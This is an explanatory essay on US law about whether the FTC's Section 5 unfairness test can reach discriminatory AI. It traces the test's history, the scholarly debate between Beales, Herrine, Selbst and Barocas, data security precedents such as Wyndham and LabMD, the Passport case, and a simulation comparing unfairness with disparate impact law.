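# Legal scholars on whether the FTC's unfairness authority reaches AI harms

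## How the FTC's unfairness test works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that polices most American businesses for anticompetitive conduct and mistreatment of consumers. Its central power is Section 5 of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. 45), which outlaws "unfair methods of competition", an antitrust provision, and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", a consumer protection provision. Legal scholars have recently begun to ask whether "unfair" in the consumer protection provision covers harms done with artificial intelligence. Section 5 applies to nearly every industry, but the FTC cannot enforce it against banks, federal credit unions, airlines, common carriers or most nonprofits.

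A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. An unfair practice need not involve any falsehood. J. Howard Beales (2003), then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, described deception as a shortcut through the unfairness analysis. Because lies almost never benefit consumers, the agency can establish liability without considering benefits. When nobody has lied, it has to weigh the practice's harms against its benefits.

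His example is International Harvester, which sold tractors whose fuel could "geyser" out and explode, without adequately warning buyers. In 1984 the FTC's commissioners found no deception, because accidents struck fewer than one tractor in 100,000 and the machines were still fit for ordinary use. But they found the inadequate warning unfair, because the injuries were substantial when they occurred, a warning would have cost the company almost nothing, and farmers had no other way to learn of the danger.

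### Why Congress wrote a test

Congress deliberately left the word "unfair" undefined in the statute for its first eighty years. Legislators in 1914 thought that listing bad practices would be "an endless task" because businesses would invent new ones as fast as Congress could write down the old. The original ban covered only unfair methods of competition. Congress added unfair and deceptive practices in 1938 so that the FTC could act for consumers without first finding an injured competitor. In a 1964 rule on cigarette labels, the FTC listed the factors it used to judge whether a practice was unfair: whether it offended public policy, whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it caused substantial injury.

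The Supreme Court gave those factors their main boost in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson Co.* (1972), a case about trading stamps. Shoppers collected S&H Green Stamps from retailers and redeemed them for gifts, and the company tried to stop other businesses from buying, selling or swapping the stamps. The FTC ordered the company to end this practice, but an appeals court threw out the order, reasoning that Section 5 reached only conduct against the letter or spirit of the antitrust laws. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and wrote that the FTC could, "like a court of equity", weigh public values beyond antitrust. A footnote quoted the 1964 factors with apparent approval. But the Court still did not uphold the order, because the commissioners had issued it on antitrust grounds alone and the agency's lawyers made the consumer-protection argument only afterwards. As Luke Herrine points out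 in *Unfairness, Reconstructed* (2025), the Court's most generous statement about consumer unfairness was therefore not needed to decide the case.

Beales writes that the commissioners of the 1970s nevertheless treated the footnote as permission to condemn a practice on any one of the factors. They could therefore condemn it for offending public policy without asking whether it hurt anyone or had any benefits. He cites a proposal that would have held advertisers of over-the-counter drugs to the exact terms that the Food and Drug Administration required on labels. He says nothing in the rulemaking record addressed whether other wording injured consumers.

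The FTC then proposed restricting television advertising to children. Tracy Westen, who ran the 1978 rulemaking, writes in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* that the first step would have banned all television advertising to children too young to understand that a commercial is trying to sell them something. For older children, up to about eleven, the proposal would have banned advertisements for the sugary foods linked to tooth decay and required disclosures or counter-advertising for other sugared foods. (Beales remembers it as a ban on all advertising directed to children, which is broader than what the FTC proposed.) Food, toy and broadcasting companies organised against it, and the Washington Post called the agency a "national nanny". Michael Pertschuk (1981), the FTC's chairman at the time, thought the ridicule did more damage than a sober objection would have, particularly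 because it came from a liberal newspaper.

Congress had urged the FTC to act on children's advertising, but it then let the agency's funding lapse for a few days, and in May 1980 it passed a law barring the FTC from using an unfairness theory to finish the children's rule. The law also cut off money for any new rule that treated commercial advertising as unfair. According to the U.S. Code, this bar ran through fiscal year 1983. Some members of Congress wanted to abolish the unfairness power altogether.

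The commissioners responded that December with a letter to two senators, the FTC's 1980 Policy Statement. They made consumer injury the main criterion, dropped the "immoral, unethical" factor as a separate ground, and kept a reduced role for public policy. Congress enacted the core of the letter as 15 U.S.C. 45(n) in the *Federal Trade Commission Act Amendments of 1994*. Under that provision, the FTC has "no authority" to call a practice unfair unless three conditions are all met: the practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits do not outweigh it.

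Scholars disagree about what to learn from this history. Beales argues that the FTC abused the vague word "unfair" until Congress gave it a principle, which was to protect consumers' choices and not second-guess them. Herrine replies that the FTC of the 1970s was fairly popular, that a newly organised business lobby turned Congress against it, and that Reagan-era officials added the "protect choice" reading to words that do not require it. The 1980 letter does contain language that supports Beales, about markets normally correcting themselves, but Congress did not put that language into the statute.

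### The three parts

Substantial injury is usually financial. The commissioners also accepted "unwarranted health and safety risks", but excluded trivial or merely speculative harm. A small harm to each person can qualify if it affects enough people. Orkin, a pest control company, had sold lifetime termite protection at a fixed annual fee. In 1980 it raised the fee on 207,000 of those contracts by an average of about seven dollars a year. The increase brought in more than $7.5 million, and the FTC found it unfair. The FTC can also act before any injury occurs, because the statute covers practices that are "likely" to cause it.

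It is unclear whether emotional harm counts as injury under the test. In its 1980 letter, the FTC said that emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair", and gave the example of an advertisement that offends some viewers' tastes. A footnote leaves a possible exception for extreme cases with clearly demonstrated tangible injury, and cites the ban on harassing late-night calls by debt collectors as a comparison. Section 45(n) does not mention emotional harm. Beales calls the injury test objective and would ordinarily exclude distress. Herrine would instead ask whether the practice invades an interest that the law already protects, whether or not the harm is emotional. A federal court in Idaho gave his view some support in 2023, in the FTC's case against Kochava, a seller of phone location data. The court accepted that a loss of privacy could count as injury because so many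 statutes protect sensitive information. The judge dismissed the FTC's first complaint but let an amended one go forward in 2024.

Under the avoidability part of the test, the FTC considers whether consumers could have protected themselves. The commissioners assumed that people normally shop around, and limited unfairness to cases where sellers create or exploit an obstacle to choice. Their examples include a furnace company whose workers dismantled furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners bought parts or service, and sellers who pushed fake cures on cancer patients. The commissioners conceded that any injury is in some sense avoidable, since a buyer could hire experts to test every product, but considered this too much to require of people.

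The main disagreement is over how much the FTC can expect consumers to do to avoid an injury. Beales argues that the agency should respect the choice of a consumer who could have chosen differently, and that it therefore cannot ban fast food or fast cars. Herrine treats avoidability as a matter of degree. A shopper who has only one supplier in town, or who would find it hard to switch, can go elsewhere only in theory, so someone has to decide how much effort is reasonable to expect. The word "reasonably" seems to call for that judgment, so both readings probably depend on it.

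Finally, the FTC weighs the injury against any benefits "to consumers or to competition", such as lower prices, convenience or new products. The company's own profit doesn't count unless it reaches consumers in some form. The commissioners also promised to consider the burdens of a remedy, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. Beales gives the example of credit cards. Shops could reduce fraud by demanding photo identification for every purchase, but the lost convenience and the damage to mail-order and internet sales would probably hurt consumers more than the fraud does. The FTC need not put a dollar figure on everything, and a Senate report on the 1994 law acknowledged that doing so would often be unnecessary or impossible.

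A hypothetical case shows how the parts of the test work together. A gym chain has 200,000 members on rolling monthly contracts at $30, and they can cancel online. The chain then emails them a truthful notice that they can now cancel only in person, on weekday mornings. Each year, 20,000 members who want to leave pay for two extra months before they manage to cancel.

The injury is $60 each, or $1.2 million a year in total, which is easily substantial because a small harm to many people counts. Members could not have avoided it by choosing another gym, because the rule did not exist when they joined. Suppose the rule also prevents 500 mistaken cancellations a year that would each have cost a member $40 to fix, for a benefit of $20,000. It also saves the chain the $50,000 cost of restoring the online form. The $1.2 million injury outweighs these $70,000 in benefits, so the practice is unfair.

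Two changes would make the case harder. If the rule had been in plain type on the sign-up page, and the gym next door let people leave online, Beales's approach would probably end the case because members could reasonably have avoided the harm. Herrine would ask whether people joining a gym really weigh the terms for leaving it. Or suppose the chain returns the whole $1.2 million through lower dues, $6 a year for every member. The money then cancels out, and the FTC's case rests on the wasted mornings. The statute doesn't specify whether $60 taken from a person who is trying to leave should weigh more than $6 given to each of ten others. Beales would have the agency stay out of closely balanced cases, while Herrine would have it consider who loses.

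### Public policy as evidence

Section 45(n) also lets the FTC consider established public policies alongside other evidence, but they "may not serve as a primary basis" for finding a practice unfair. The 1980 letter had allowed policy a larger role, since it treated some policies as clear enough to settle the question of injury by themselves. Its example was a mail-order firm that sued its customers in courts too far away for them to reach. The FTC had condemned this by analogy to the constitutional guarantee of due process, and thought it had hardly needed to measure the harm. Since Section 45(n) became law in 1994, the FTC would have to measure the harm in such a case.

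Public policy can still play a supporting role, but scholars disagree about how large. Beales reads the clause as keeping the agency out of "essentially political choices" about which policies to pursue. Herrine reads it as a ban on skipping the three-part test, which leaves the FTC free to use other laws to show that a given loss is an injury. The text allows this, provided that the agency still proves the loss happened or probably will. Policy can also count against the FTC. The commissioners said in 1980 that if another statute permits a practice, that is a reason to reconsider whether the practice does net harm.

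### How the FTC uses the power

The oldest route is the administrative complaint. To issue one, the commissioners need "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law and that a case would be in the public interest. Agency staff must then prove the three parts of the test to an administrative law judge. Either side can appeal to the commissioners. A company that loses there can go to a federal court of appeals, which must accept the agency's findings of fact if evidence supports them. Herrine finds that courts have also mostly deferred to the agency on the legal meaning of "unfair", though some judges now think the word is too open-ended to justify deference.

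Winning this way gets the FTC an order to stop. The company can be fined only if it later violates the order. The statute sets the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, and that figure now rises each year with inflation. To get money back for consumers, the FTC must file a separate lawsuit and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent", according to the FTC's overview of its enforcement powers (2025). Many unfair practices would not meet that standard.

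The FTC can also go straight to a federal judge, show that a company is violating the law or is about to, and ask for an injunction. To get a permanent injunction, it has to prove the same three parts of the unfairness test. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, such a suit cannot by itself win refunds.

Companies often settle instead by consent order. The company accepts binding terms without admitting liability and gives up its right to judicial review, and the FTC takes public comments, normally for thirty days, before making the order final. No court decides whether the legal theory was right, so Congress provided in 1994 that a consent order, unlike a win in a contested administrative case, does not let the FTC seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing. A theory that appears only in consent orders therefore binds only the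 companies that signed them.

The FTC can also write a rule for everyone under the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975. Besides satisfying the three-part test, it must have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent", define it "with specificity", and hold hearings that allow interested parties some cross-examination. A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces penalties for a first offence. The procedure is slow, and the agency remains wary after the backlash to its 1978 proposal to restrict advertising to children. By Herrine's count, it started no rule based on unfairness alone between 1993 and the Biden administration.

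### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The debate over AI and unfairness borrows two ideas of discrimination from civil rights law. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait, and it requires proof of intent. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice, such as a height requirement that screens out most women, falls harder on a protected group, regardless of intent. Congress wrote the three steps of a disparate impact case into employment law in 1991. First, the worker identifies a specific practice and shows, usually with statistics, that it has an unequal effect. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt, meaning another practice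 that would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller unequal effect. Section 5 doesn't use either term or list any protected groups.

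## Selbst and Barocas's case for treating discriminatory AI as unfair

Scholars proposed Section 5 as a remedy for harmful predictions years before the current debate about AI. Hirsch (2015), in *That's Unfair! Or is it?*, wrote about "big data", meaning using correlations in huge datasets to predict what people will do. One of his examples came from a 2008 FTC complaint, which alleged that the credit card company CompuCredit cut the credit of customers who used their cards to pay for marriage counselling, psychotherapy, billiards or tyre retreading.

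Hirsch's hardest example is a lender that uses a model to find people at high risk of a heart attack and refuses them loans. These people do not count as disabled under the Americans with Disabilities Act, so discrimination law does not protect them unless the model also singles out, say, a racial group. The refusals hurt people who may never fall ill but might lower interest rates for everyone else. Hirsch argued that the three-part test is suited to weighing harms against benefits like these, and that the FTC could take its idea of harm from existing privacy and civil rights laws. He did not weigh the lender's case himself, so it is hard to tell whether the lender would win.

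Slaughter, Kopec and Batal (2021) supported the idea in *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, when Rebecca Slaughter was an FTC commissioner. They trace many algorithmic harms to design flaws, including poor training data and a failure to test. Amazon, for example, trained a hiring model on résumés from mostly male applicants, and abandoned it before deployment because it discriminated against women. Slaughter thought that shutting someone out of an opportunity because of race or sex could be unfair, but she called unfairness "an imperfect tool". It is difficult to prove what injury an unequal outcome caused, and the FTC would also have to address avoidability and benefits.

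In *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, and Solon Barocas, a researcher at Microsoft and Cornell, think that it will mostly "not be difficult" to show that discriminatory AI is unfair. They also answer the objections that unfairness does not include discrimination and that such a large question needs clearer authority from Congress. They want the FTC to deal with cases that civil rights law misses, not to replace that law. They group these cases by four gaps in the law's coverage: domains, actors, harms and business practices.

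### Four gaps in discrimination law

Most American discrimination statutes apply to particular domains, such as employment, credit and housing, and to concrete decisions within them. The Regulatory Review's *How the FTC Could Regulate Algorithmic Discrimination* recounts Selbst and Barocas's example of a case outside those domains, a phone whose face recognition works worse for some demographic groups. The maker has sold everyone the same phone at the same price and has not refused anyone a job, a loan or a home. A federal statute on discrimination in contracts covers sales, but it requires proof of intent, and the maker may simply have trained its software on too few dark-skinned faces.

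Employment law also leaves out some of the companies behind hiring tests. The main federal statute, Title VII, covers employers, employment agencies and unions. A company that sells a screening test to employers is normally none of these, even if hundreds of firms use its test. A rejected applicant can sue the employer, but the employer may know little about how the test works, and the vendor can keep selling it to others. The FTC could pursue the vendor directly. The gap in Title VII may be narrower than it looked in 2023, because in 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant's suit to proceed against Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

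The vendor example also raises the question of who counts as a "consumer" under the three-part test. The job applicant didn't buy the hiring test, and the employer who did may be happy with it. When the FTC asked for comments in August 2022 on a possible rule about commercial surveillance, it said it was using "consumer" to include workers. Section 45(n) does not define the word, so a vendor could ask a court to read it more narrowly.

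Discrimination suits usually begin with someone who lost something, such as a job or a flat, but software can also demean people without taking anything from them. In 2015, Google's photo app labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas. The Regulatory Review reports that Selbst and Barocas would let the FTC count damage to the "social standing of a group of consumers overall" as an injury. This is probably their most ambitious claim, because no individual consumer could put a figure on such an injury.

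The last gap is conduct that makes discrimination more likely but doesn't itself discriminate, such as releasing a face recognition system without checking how well it works on different groups. Upturn (2022), a research and advocacy group, complained that civil rights laws do not require companies to take comprehensive steps to measure and redress algorithmic discrimination. Under Section 5, failing to check could itself be the unfair practice if it made injury likely. The FTC moved in this direction in a 2023 policy statement on biometric information, such as data about faces, voices and fingerprints. According to a law firm's commentary, *FTC Adopts Policy Statement on Biometric Data*, the statement carries a "strong implication" that companies must not use technology they haven't tested for disparate impact.

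The FTC would also have some advantages over a private plaintiff, who must show "concrete" and "particularized" harm to sue in federal court and often has to organise a class action. The FTC only has to show that injury is likely. This matters because, as *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) points out, some AI injuries show up only in statistics about a group. For example, a woman whose phone keeps failing to recognise her can't tell whether the software has trouble with her skin or her glasses.

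Selbst and Barocas also compare the FTC favourably with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which cannot issue rules for private employers or bring cases against them in its own tribunal. But an employee who wins a discrimination suit can get back pay, while the FTC often cannot get any money for the people it protects.

### The phone and the three-part test

An example with invented numbers shows how the test would apply to the phone. A company sells two million phones, 300,000 of them to people with dark skin. Each owner unlocks the phone 40 times a day. Face recognition fails one time in ten for dark-skinned owners and one time in a hundred for most others. Dark-skinned owners therefore type a passcode 3.6 extra times a day. At three seconds each time, they lose about 66 minutes a year. If an hour is worth $10, each of them loses about $11 a year, and together they lose about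 $3.3 million.

Orkin's customers each lost about seven dollars a year, so the injury here is not obviously too small to count. But Orkin took money, whereas for the phone the FTC would have to put a dollar value on a few seconds of irritation. If the phone also has a good fingerprint reader, the loss might be almost nothing.

Selbst and Barocas would also count as an injury the insult of owning a phone that works properly only for other people. They argue that a biased product offends the dignity of the whole group it disadvantages, and that this offence is substantial enough to satisfy the statute. This is the weakest part of their argument about injury, and a cautious FTC lawyer would probably lead with the lost time instead. Whether emotional harm counts is already unsettled, and harm to a group's social standing is even harder to fit into the test because it extends to people who never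 bought the phone. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) still lists the meaning of "substantial injury" in algorithmic lending among the questions that regulators have left largely unresolved.

The main argument on avoidability is that people cannot protect themselves from a system they can't see into. Hirsch wrote that few consumers can find out what data companies collect about them, and that fewer still can understand what companies infer from it. The argument fits the hiring test well, because an applicant generally doesn't know how the test scored her or anyone else, and she can't look for a fairer one without giving up the job. Sloan and Warner (2020), in *Beyond Bias*, go further and argue that a lack of information is presumptively unfair.

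The argument is much weaker for the phone. The owner will notice within a day or two that it keeps failing, and many shops give refunds. In the Orkin case, the appeals court said that consumers can also avoid an injury by undoing it afterwards, if they know how. The FTC could answer that few people can test face recognition properly before buying, that an owner sees only her own failures and may blame the lighting, and that returning a phone is more trouble than $11 is worth. Herrine's view that avoidability is a matter of degree would help the agency, while Beales's respect for consumers' choices would hurt it.

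If the maker printed on the box that face recognition works less well on dark skin, buyers could choose another phone, and the FTC's case would be much weaker. But the insult would, if anything, be worse. An avoidability requirement makes sense for termite contracts, but it fits badly with the idea that the injury is to a group's standing.

The result of the balancing test depends on which benefits the FTC counts. Suppose that face recognition saves all two million owners time worth $20 million a year. If the FTC has to weigh the $3.3 million injury against that $20 million, it loses. Selbst and Barocas argue that it should not count the benefits of the whole product. In their account, as The Regulatory Review describes it, the FTC has asked in discrimination cases whether the costs are "strictly necessary to achieve the benefits". Most owners' time savings don't depend on the software failing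 for anybody else, so the FTC would leave those savings out of the comparison. It would still count the money that the company saved by not collecting more varied photographs or retraining the software. If that one-time saving was $1 million, the injury is larger, even if the company passed all of it on to buyers through lower prices.

This seems right when the repair is cheap. But suppose the repair would cost $10 million and owners keep their phones for two years. The lost time is then worth about $6.6 million. If the company skips the repair and passes the saving on to buyers, the FTC loses unless the dignitary harm makes up the difference.

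The argument also depends on how narrowly the FTC may describe the practice. Its commissioners disagreed about this in 2014, when Apple settled a complaint about children's purchases in games. Apple had not told parents that entering their password also allowed further purchases for fifteen minutes. The majority focused on the missing notice and saw little benefit in omitting it. Joshua Wright, who dissented, thought the agency should also count the convenience of Apple's design for its many other customers.

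Section 45(n) doesn't mention strict necessity. A strict necessity rule would work much like the search for a less discriminatory alternative in disparate impact law. But Gillis and colleagues warn against treating unfairness and disparate impact law as identical, noting that the unfairness test involves a kind of cost-benefit balancing that disparate impact law largely lacks. The phone maker would make the same point. The FTC's best answer is probably that there is very little to outweigh an injury that a company could cheaply prevent. That answer doesn't require a strict necessity rule.

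### Enforcement on the model of data security

Selbst and Barocas suggest that the FTC treat discriminatory AI roughly as it has treated companies with poor data security. Over two decades, the agency has published guidance on good security and reached consent orders with companies whose security was bad. Selbst and Barocas call this a "pseudo-common law approach", because companies learn the rules from one case after another. Since no network is perfectly secure, the FTC asks whether a company took reasonable steps to reduce the risk, rather than treating every successful hack as a violation.

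Under this approach, a phone maker might have to measure error rates for different skin tones before launch and retrain the software if it found a large gap. It would probably avoid liability for a small gap that remained, but not if it had never tested. The FTC had already published some guidance of this kind, including a 2021 blog post that warned companies against selling or using biased algorithms. Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Tough Line in First AI Discrimination Case Under Section 5* describes the agency's 2023 facial recognition case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid as its most concrete guidance to that point.

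Consent orders can require more than testing. In 2021 the FTC alleged that Everalbum, a photo storage company, had broken its promises about when it would use face recognition. Everalbum agreed to delete both the data and the models it had built from users' pictures. Slaughter and colleagues praise this remedy because it stops a company from profiting from an algorithm it developed with illegally collected data. Everalbum was a deception case, though, and a biased model built from lawfully collected data would raise a different question about what to delete.

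The data security programme has had two serious tests in court. Hirsch notes that every company the FTC accused of unfair data security settled until it sued the Wyndham hotel group. Hackers had broken into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and obtained payment card details. The FTC said more than 619,000 customers were affected, and alleged that at least one hotel's system used "micros" as both username and password. Wyndham argued that the unfairness power did not cover data security, and that the FTC had never told companies what security the law required.

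The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015). On the second, it held that the statute itself gave Wyndham fair notice, because a company can foresee that very poor security might fail a test that weighs injuries against benefits. The ruling helps Selbst and Barocas considerably, since it means the FTC can apply the three-part test to a new technology without first writing a rule.

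But the judges also said that earlier consent orders "were of little use" to a company trying to learn what the law required, because the companies that signed them admitted nothing and the orders mostly concerned future conduct. They found the FTC's published complaints and its 2007 guide for businesses more helpful. Wyndham settled a few months later, so no court decided whether its security had been unfair. The password also made it an easy case for the agency. AI developers have more room to argue about what counts as reasonable, because there are several statistical measures of fairness and a model generally can't satisfy all of them at once when groups differ in what it predicts, such as how often they repay loans.

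LabMD, a small medical testing laboratory, did better than Wyndham. A file-sharing program on one of its computers had exposed the records of about 9,300 patients. An administrative law judge dismissed the FTC's case in 2015 because the agency had not shown that the exposure had harmed anyone or probably would. The commissioners reversed that decision and held, among other things, that exposing sensitive medical information was a substantial injury in itself. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018) another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, threw out the commissioners' order, mainly because it required a "reasonably designed" security programme without specifying what the programme had to contain. The judges reasoned that no court could punish LabMD for disobeying such a vague order without inventing the standard itself. They assumed, without deciding, that the poor security had been unfair.

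An order that told an AI company to take reasonable steps against discrimination would have the same defect. To be safe, the FTC would have to specify which groups the company must test for, how often, and perhaps how large a gap between them is allowed. The agency began writing more detailed data security orders after LabMD. Detail makes an order easier to enforce, but it reduces the flexibility that attracted Selbst and Barocas to this model.

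The Eleventh Circuit also wrote that an unfairness claim must rest on a well-established policy found in the Constitution, statutes or common law. It is not clear how this requirement fits with Section 45(n), which makes public policy optional evidence. If other courts adopt the requirement, the FTC could easily defend a case about a biased hiring test by pointing to Title VII. A case about the phone would be harder to defend, because Selbst and Barocas chose that example to show a harm that discrimination law does not cover. The agency might have to rely on negligence law, as the Eleventh Circuit did in LabMD.

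Critics also object that settlements are not law. Justin Hurwitz argues in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016) that a real common law depends on courts deciding disputes, which the FTC's settlements avoid. A company may sign a consent order because a lawsuit would cost more than compliance, whatever it thinks of the legal theory. The technology policy think tank TechFreedom, in its filing *DOJ RFI on State Laws Having Significant Adverse Effects* (2025), urges states to follow the Section 5 case law that the FTC and federal courts developed together. That case law contains very little about data security and, so far, even less about biased AI.

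Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog had defended the practice in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), arguing that privacy lawyers study the settlements much as they would study precedents. They are probably right about that, since a lawyer advising the phone maker would want to know what the FTC is likely to sue over, and past settlements are good evidence of it. But if the phone maker refused to settle, the judge would not have to follow those settlements.

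A later set of commissioners may change the FTC's approach. Khan, Levine and Nguyen (2025), in *After Notice and Choice*, call the agency's recent work on data abuses a "durable blueprint" but concede that the change of administration makes its direction uncertain. Lina Khan chaired the FTC until January 2025. The advocacy group Free Press reports in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that the agency has since dropped disparate impact claims.

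A formal rule under the Magnuson-Moss Act would last longer, because new commissioners could not repeal it without another slow procedure. Selbst and Barocas thought the agency should work on rules and settlements at the same time. The FTC asked about algorithmic discrimination in its August 2022 request for comments, but it had not proposed a rule by the time Khan left.

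## How the test has been applied to discrimination and AI tools

The FTC first called discrimination unfair in an October 2022 case against a car dealer, Passport Automotive Group. Passport arranged loans for its customers and normally added two percentage points to the interest rate. Employees could lower or waive this markup for a customer who had a competing offer or could afford only a certain monthly payment. They had to write down the reason so a colleague could check it, but the FTC alleged that Passport did not follow its own rules. Between August 2017 and August 2020, Black customers paid an average of $291 more in interest than similar white customers, and Latino customers paid $235 more. Upturn notes that a finance company had warned Passport in writing about the pattern at two of its dealerships.

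In its complaint, the FTC did not allege that an algorithm caused these markups, but the same theory would cover a lender whose software charged Black borrowers more. One count relied on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and another relied on the three-part unfairness test. Passport settled, and the commissioners approved the settlement four to one, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's commentary, *Update on Discrimination and Unfairness*. But one of the four, Christine Wilson, rejected the unfairness count, so only three of the five commissioners supported that count.

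### Phillips's objection and the replies

Noah Phillips, who voted against the settlement, would have accepted most of the case without the unfairness count. In his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips* (2022), he pointed out that the lending count already covered the markups and that the unfairness count did not get customers any more money. He thought its only purpose was to announce that the FTC now policed discrimination.

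"The FTC Act is not an antidiscrimination statute," Phillips wrote. When Congress bans discrimination, it uses the word and names the protected groups and the settings where the ban applies. Section 5 does none of this. He warned that the FTC could therefore challenge prices that vary with customer loyalty, a dating app that lets users choose partners by religion, or a music service that recommends men more often than women.

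These examples are less alarming than they look, because the FTC would still have to prove all three parts of the test. A listener who hears more Ed Sheeran than Taylor Swift is unlikely to have suffered a substantial injury, and the musicians are not the service's customers in the ordinary sense. But Phillips is right that the commissioners, not Congress, would choose which groups to protect, because under the test an extra $291 charged to Black customers is no different from an extra $291 charged to left-handed customers.

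He also objected that the FTC could "condemn conduct covered by antidiscrimination laws but permitted by them". A lender with a good business reason for its policy wins under disparate impact law if nobody can identify a less discriminatory alternative, but it could lose under the three-part test if the commissioners thought the injury outweighed the benefits.

His last complaint about the test was that the majority had treated the unequal prices as the practice. In a disparate impact case, the practice would be letting employees set markups as they liked, and the unequal prices would be its effect. Letting employees cut the markup helps customers who have a better offer elsewhere, but it is hard to see how a racial gap in prices could benefit anyone. So if the gap is treated as the practice, the company has almost no benefits to weigh against the harm.

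In an earlier, similar case against the Napleton car dealerships, Chair Lina Khan and Rebecca Slaughter wrote that discrimination based on protected status "is a substantial injury to consumers", and that a benefit does not count if the company could have achieved it without discriminating. In Passport, they and Alvaro Bedoya added that the FTC often charges the same conduct under several laws. Upturn's example is Bronx Honda, a dealer the FTC accused in 2020 of adding charges that customers had not agreed to. The agency called the charges unfair, and said they also broke the lending law because Black and Hispanic customers paid more. This answers the complaint about duplication but not Phillips's main point, because the charges were unfair for lack of consent, whatever the customer's race.

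Selbst and Barocas's argument suggests a better reply. They argue that the FTC does not need a discrimination statute, because an injury that meets the three-part test is unfair whether or not another law would call it discrimination. Phillips answered an earlier version of this argument by saying that the gaps in discrimination law "are in fact lines drawn by the legislature". Some clearly are. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in hotels, restaurants and theatres but not in most shops, which Congress could easily have included. Congress is much less likely to have considered companies that sell hiring software, or phones that recognise some faces better than others, and decided to exclude them.

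Upturn answered Phillips in November 2022, arguing that a lender could rarely show that it lacked a less discriminatory alternative, because developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but differ in how they treat each group. If so, the conflict he feared would seldom arise. There was no such conflict in Passport, where the complaint also alleged that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the company's needs. Upturn also cites the Department of Transportation, which wrote in a 2004 consent order with American Airlines that a ban on "unfair" airline practices covers discrimination. The precedent is helpful but weak, because the airline settled and the department relied on other laws that dealt with discrimination more directly.

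### A simulated lender

Whether the two laws conflict is partly an empirical question. In *Algorithmic UDAP*, Gillis and colleagues tested it by applying simplified versions of both to the same prediction models.

The researchers used three public datasets. The models predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000, whether German borrowers were good or bad credit risks, and whether lenders had approved mortgage applications from the Boston area. The researchers compared white and non-white people in the American data, and men and women in the German data. For each dataset, they trained many versions of five common types of model, some with software designed to reduce disparities. They kept between 250 and 464 models per dataset, all within 10% of the best model's accuracy.

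They then picked one model to be the lender's and looked for others that the law might require the lender to use instead. They measured each model's accuracy and disparity, meaning the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions.

For disparate impact, they set a cap on lost accuracy. A fairer model counts as an alternative only if it is nearly as accurate as the lender's, and the loosest cap they tried was 2 percentage points. For unfairness, they let the lender's accuracy trade against disparity:

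L ≤ c × D

Here L is the accuracy lost by switching models and D is the disparity removed, both in percentage points. c is how much accuracy the law would allow a model to lose for each point of disparity it removes. They tried 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for c. At 0.25, a model must remove four points of disparity for every point of accuracy it loses.

In an invented example, a lender's model is right 80% of the time and approves 60% of men and 48% of women. A rival model is right 77% of the time and narrows the approval gap from 12 points to 4. The loss in accuracy (L) is therefore 3 points, and the reduction in the gap (D) is 8. The rival's loss exceeds the 2-point cap, so disparate impact law would let the lender keep its model. Under the unfairness rule, the rival passes if L is less than c × D. It passes at c = 1, because 3 is less than 8, and at c = 0.5, because 3 is less than 4, but fails at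 c = 0.25, because 3 is more than 2. At the two higher values of c, the lender breaks the unfairness rule by keeping a model that disparate impact law permits.

Gillis and colleagues found cases like this in their data. In the German dataset, one model passed the unfairness rule at every value of c but failed every version of the cap. Some of the German models almost eliminated the gap between men and women but lost 4.5 points of accuracy. In the Boston data, one model failed the cap but passed the unfairness rule at two values of c.

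A lender that refused to switch models could also lose a disparate impact case but win an unfairness case. One census model removed only 0.75 points of disparity and lost less than one point of accuracy. It passed the looser caps but failed the unfairness rule even at c = 1. Another Boston model was both fairer and more accurate than the lender's, so either law would favour it.

These results support part of Phillips's objection. A model can be unfair under the three-part test even though disparate impact law allows it, and even when the FTC counts benefits as narrowly as Selbst and Barocas want. But the test was more lenient than disparate impact law in some cases, so it isn't simply a broader discrimination law. The conflict in the simulation is also milder than the one Phillips described. He imagined a company with no less discriminatory alternative, whereas the simulated lender has one,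 but using it would reduce accuracy by more than disparate impact law would require the lender to accept.

The Boston model that improved on both accuracy and fairness seems to support Upturn, but the researchers made such a model easier to find by deliberately giving the Boston lender one that others could beat on both measures. They argue that this is realistic, because a company that looks only for accuracy will rarely find the fairest of several equally accurate models. For the other two datasets, they gave the lender the most accurate model they had found, so any fairer one had to be less accurate.

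The answer depends most on c and on the cap, and neither number comes from a statute. The 2-point cap reflects what some lenders do in practice. If a court allowed a loss of 3 points, the hypothetical lender above would lose under both laws. The researchers also assumed that accuracy was the only benefit, leaving out lower prices and wider access to loans, and did not model whether consumers could reasonably avoid the harm. They present their rules as one reasonable reading of each law and call for regulators to clarify both.

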